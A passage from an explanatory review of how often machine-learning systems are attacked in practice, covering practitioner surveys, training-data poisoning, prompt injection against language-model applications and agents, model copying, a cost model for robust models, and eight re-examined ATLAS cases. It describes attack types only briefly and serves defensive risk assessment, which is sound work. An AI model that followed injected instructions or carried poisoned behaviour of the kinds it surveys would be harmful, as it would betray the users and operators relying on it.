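| 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16 | – | – |
| No answer | 19 | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than real systems allow. The mismatch in query limits is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24 per cent of the systems allowed at least 1,000 queries.

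The mismatch is clearer for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but only 6.6 per cent of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data. Attackers can also tamper with data before a company collects it, and many companies used some data from public sources. Nearly half took a model from someone else and trained it further, and an attacker could already have poisoned that model.

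Grosse and colleagues suggest that the limited access may help explain why companies reported so few incidents. They also asked respondents whether they had encountered an attack, but did not publish a figure in the paper. When they asked respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, the answers clustered around 50. This looked like guessing, so the team did not use the answers.

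### Surveys that cover language models

A higher share of organisations reported attacks in a more recent survey. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Twenty-nine per cent said their organisations had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications in the previous 12 months, and 32 per cent said they had experienced an attack that used an application's prompt.

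These figures cannot be compared directly with the 3.6 per cent from 2022, because Gartner asked security leaders about their whole organisation, while Grosse and colleagues asked individual practitioners, most of whom worked on models. Grosse and colleagues also counted only cases in which someone had got round a system, whereas Gartner's figures may include failed attacks. Attacks through prompts have almost certainly become more common, because far more companies now have applications that take prompts, but the surveys do not show whether a given application is more likely to suffer a successful attack than before.

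Other recent surveys measure opinion. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by Darktrace, which sells security products, reports that 92 per cent of security leaders were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security, and 44 per cent were extremely or very concerned about language models from outside suppliers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes people who were only slightly concerned. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found more concern about attacks among people with a background in security, but they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference.

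Companies that rent a language model need to prepare differently from those that train their own. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), staff at a small company that relied on outside services tried three methods of listing possible threats. They preferred the one that came with software and a catalogue of threats specific to generative AI, and asked for templates and short training sessions. One company's ratings are weak evidence, but six years earlier, organisations had similarly told Kumar and colleagues that they wanted tools and guidance.

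### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies that want to protect a model should try changing the system around it before changing the model itself. A robust model, meaning one trained to withstand attacks, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train and usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs.

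They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

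z = pA.

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it. By this rule, the 13-point loss in accuracy that Ehrenberg and colleagues measured on photographs would be worthwhile only if at least 14 per cent of inputs were attacks.

An attack may do more harm than an ordinary error, because a borrower approved by mistake may still repay the loan, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy, instead of 0.95, and still be the better choice.

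Raff and colleagues had no measurements of p, so they rated it by judgement for different attacks. They considered evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They put p close to zero for white-box attacks, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an attacker who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record.

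The practitioners also thought that stealing a model made little sense, since a competitor could build its own and would always be behind if it relied on copying. Anthropic later accused three companies of copying its model through thousands of accounts, which, if true, is evidence against this view.

### Eight published cases

Raff and colleagues then re-examined eight published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. Most came from ATLAS, a public collection kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. For each case they looked for six possible reasons to doubt the danger:

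1. The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal.
2. The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.
3. Existing measures outside machine learning would largely have prevented it.
4. Researchers had tested it only on prepared data and not on a complete system.
5. Researchers had attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.
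6. An outsider had reported the weakness and the owner had responded, so there was a plausible attacker but perhaps no actual crime.

The first, second and fifth reasons concern motive. For example, a person who wants to pass unnoticed gains little from wearing a printed patch on a hat to stop a camera from recognising their face, because a guard who saw the strange patch would probably look more closely.

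| Case | Who did it | Raff and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless-looking text to malware to fool a commercial detector | Researchers | A robust model is one of the few remedies |
| Copying a translation service | Researchers | Copying every language pair may cost as much as building a service |
| Patch on a hat | Researchers | Conspicuous, and easy to crop out of the picture |
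| Evading a company's spam filter by practising on a copy | Researchers | Other parts of the system still worked |
| Playing a sound to pass a voice check | Researchers | Accept only registered devices |
| Face-recognition data and code left open online | No known attacker | Store the originals offline and mark the working copy; a robust model should follow |
| Getting past a Chinese tax office's face check with stolen photos and faked video | Criminals | Use fingerprints or register people in person |
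| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | A competitor, which denied it | No remedy needed |

Only the last two cases involved someone accused of attacking for gain. The tax fraud brought in $77 million, so an attack that ordinary measures could have prevented can still cause large losses.

For other systems, Raff and colleagues recommend requiring users to provide a credit card or a security key before they can send queries, and retraining the model often enough that existing attacks stop working. They also suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, which would reveal any later change to either. People could still poison the data before anyone signed it, as the employees who sabotaged their labelling did.

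The eight cases are weak evidence of how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues left out ATLAS cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay. Evtimov and colleagues found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than the kind researchers usually study, and just as hard to defend against. Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages also used simple tricks. A company could therefore suffer many simple attacks even if it faced little risk from the optimised attacks in the review.

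### Whether few reports mean low risk

Many practitioners focus on ordinary security because there have been few incidents involving machine-learning systems. In the 2022 survey, half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely. Raff and colleagues argue that hospitals suffer mainly from ransomware, in which criminals lock up their data and demand payment, because attacking a hospital's models would take more effort for less money.

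The opposing argument is that defenders miss many attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no way to detect an attack on a model. Evtimov and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a model is under attack or has received an unfamiliar input, as with the self-driving vehicles in the 2022 survey.

Like providers' counts, survey results depend on how many attacks people notice. A reported share of 3.6 per cent could mean that 3.6 per cent of organisations were attacked and all reported it, or that 36 per cent were attacked and one in ten reported it. Such surveys therefore cannot settle the dispute without a separate estimate of how many attacks defenders miss.

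In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that people who had encountered an attack worked in organisations with more safeguards. The attacks may have prompted the safeguards, but organisations with safeguards such as an incident-response plan may also be better at noticing attacks.

Even if the risk has been low so far, it may rise. *CourtGuard* (2025) notes that language-model systems open to prompt injection increasingly have access to medical records, financial data and trade secrets. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) argues that the danger of prompt injection is slowing the adoption of agents. If so, thefts may have been few partly because companies have not yet given agents much to steal. Incidents could then rise quickly once companies become less cautious, even if attackers become no more skilled.

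Raff and colleagues also expect the risk to grow, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary weaknesses. They already recommend considering robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. They therefore disagree with people who fear hidden attacks mainly about how large the risk is now and how soon it will rise.

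If attacks are rare, people who check a random sample of a model's inputs should find almost none. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for any system. If experts check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 0.1 per cent of all inputs. But a service with a million inputs a day could still receive up to 1,000 attacks a day, and the experts would have to recognise any attacks they saw.

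An operator can test how well its staff detect attacks by secretly sending known attacks to its own system. Suppose the staff notice 3 of 30 planted attacks and 5 real ones over the same period. If real attacks are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 50 real attacks. If the staff instead notice 27 of the 30, there were probably only five or six, and the low number of reports would be good evidence that there were few attacks.

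Running a new detector on last year's inputs can help an operator tell whether attacks have increased or were previously missed. If the detector finds many attacks that nobody noticed at the time, the earlier counts were too low. If it finds few in last year's inputs but many in this year's, attacks have probably increased, though the detector may miss older methods.

Researchers could test whether access to money attracts attackers by setting up two decoy agents that differ only in whether they appear able to make payments. If incentives matter as much as people fear, the one that appears able to pay should receive more attacks, and attackers should make more attempts before giving up. If both receive the same few crude attempts, attackers are probably not yet choosing targets by what an agent can access.
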